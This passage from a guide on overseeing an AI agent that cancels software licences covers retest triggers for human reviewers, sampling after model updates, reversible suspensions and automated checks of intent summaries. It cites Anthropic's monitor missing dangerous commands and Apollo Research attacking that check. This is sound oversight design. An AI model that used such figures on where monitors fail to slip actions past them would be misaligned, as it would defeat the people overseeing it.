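| Approvals become much faster or more frequent | Audit approved summaries |
| Reviewers catch too few planted errors, or an audit finds too many missed ones | Restrict the agent immediately, then repeat the full test |
| Reviewers catch more than about 90 per cent of the planted errors | Replace the easiest ones and check whether the rate holds |
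| A year passes without any of these | Repeat a small version of the test |

Checking a sample of summaries after a model update, before repeating the full study, keeps the cost down. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and few companies could run a full study after each. A sample of 300 summaries has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example of an error that affects 1 per cent of them. The company should also make sure its supplier announces new versions, so that it knows when to check.

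The developer's own measurements can't replace checks in daily use. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a one-line mistake in a widely used training library that corrupted training while the main measure of progress kept improving as usual.

### When reviewers fall short

If reviewers fail a retest, the company can limit what their approval authorises. Anthropic's auto mode does this for some actions. Its automated check is designed never to approve sending code or passwords outside the user's systems, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Similarly, the manager's approval might be enough to cancel five licences, while a longer list would also need the agreement of each team that is about to lose one.

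Another option is to make mistakes easier to undo. Anthropic graded harm partly by reversibility, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a live database and 10 for irreversible damage across a company. The licence agent's mistakes could score lower on such a scale if it suspended licences instead of cancelling them. The suspension has to last long enough for someone to notice the mistake. A designer who opens a program every 60 days has only an even chance of needing it during a 30-day suspension, so 60 days would be safer.

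The company can also add an automated check that compares the summary with the request. In the earlier example, 2 per cent of summaries were wrong and the company could tolerate 0.2 per cent of tasks going ahead with an error. If reviewers catch only 40 per cent of errors, the check must catch at least 83 per cent of the errors they miss. Since people and automated checks can miss the same errors, the tester should test the check on summaries that reviewers wrongly approved.

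Automated checks also miss things, and they need a new test when they are updated. Anthropic's check missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the coding experiment. In a separate exercise, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the check with artificial examples. Anthropic then strengthened it, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On examples Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but it missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught.

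In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped some of people's earlier choices, and they failed to notice 91 per cent of the swaps. Fifteen language models acting as judges noticed nearly all the swaps of their own choices while their earlier reasoning was still in view, but missed more than half once it was removed. An automated check on intent summaries should therefore be given the manager's original message.
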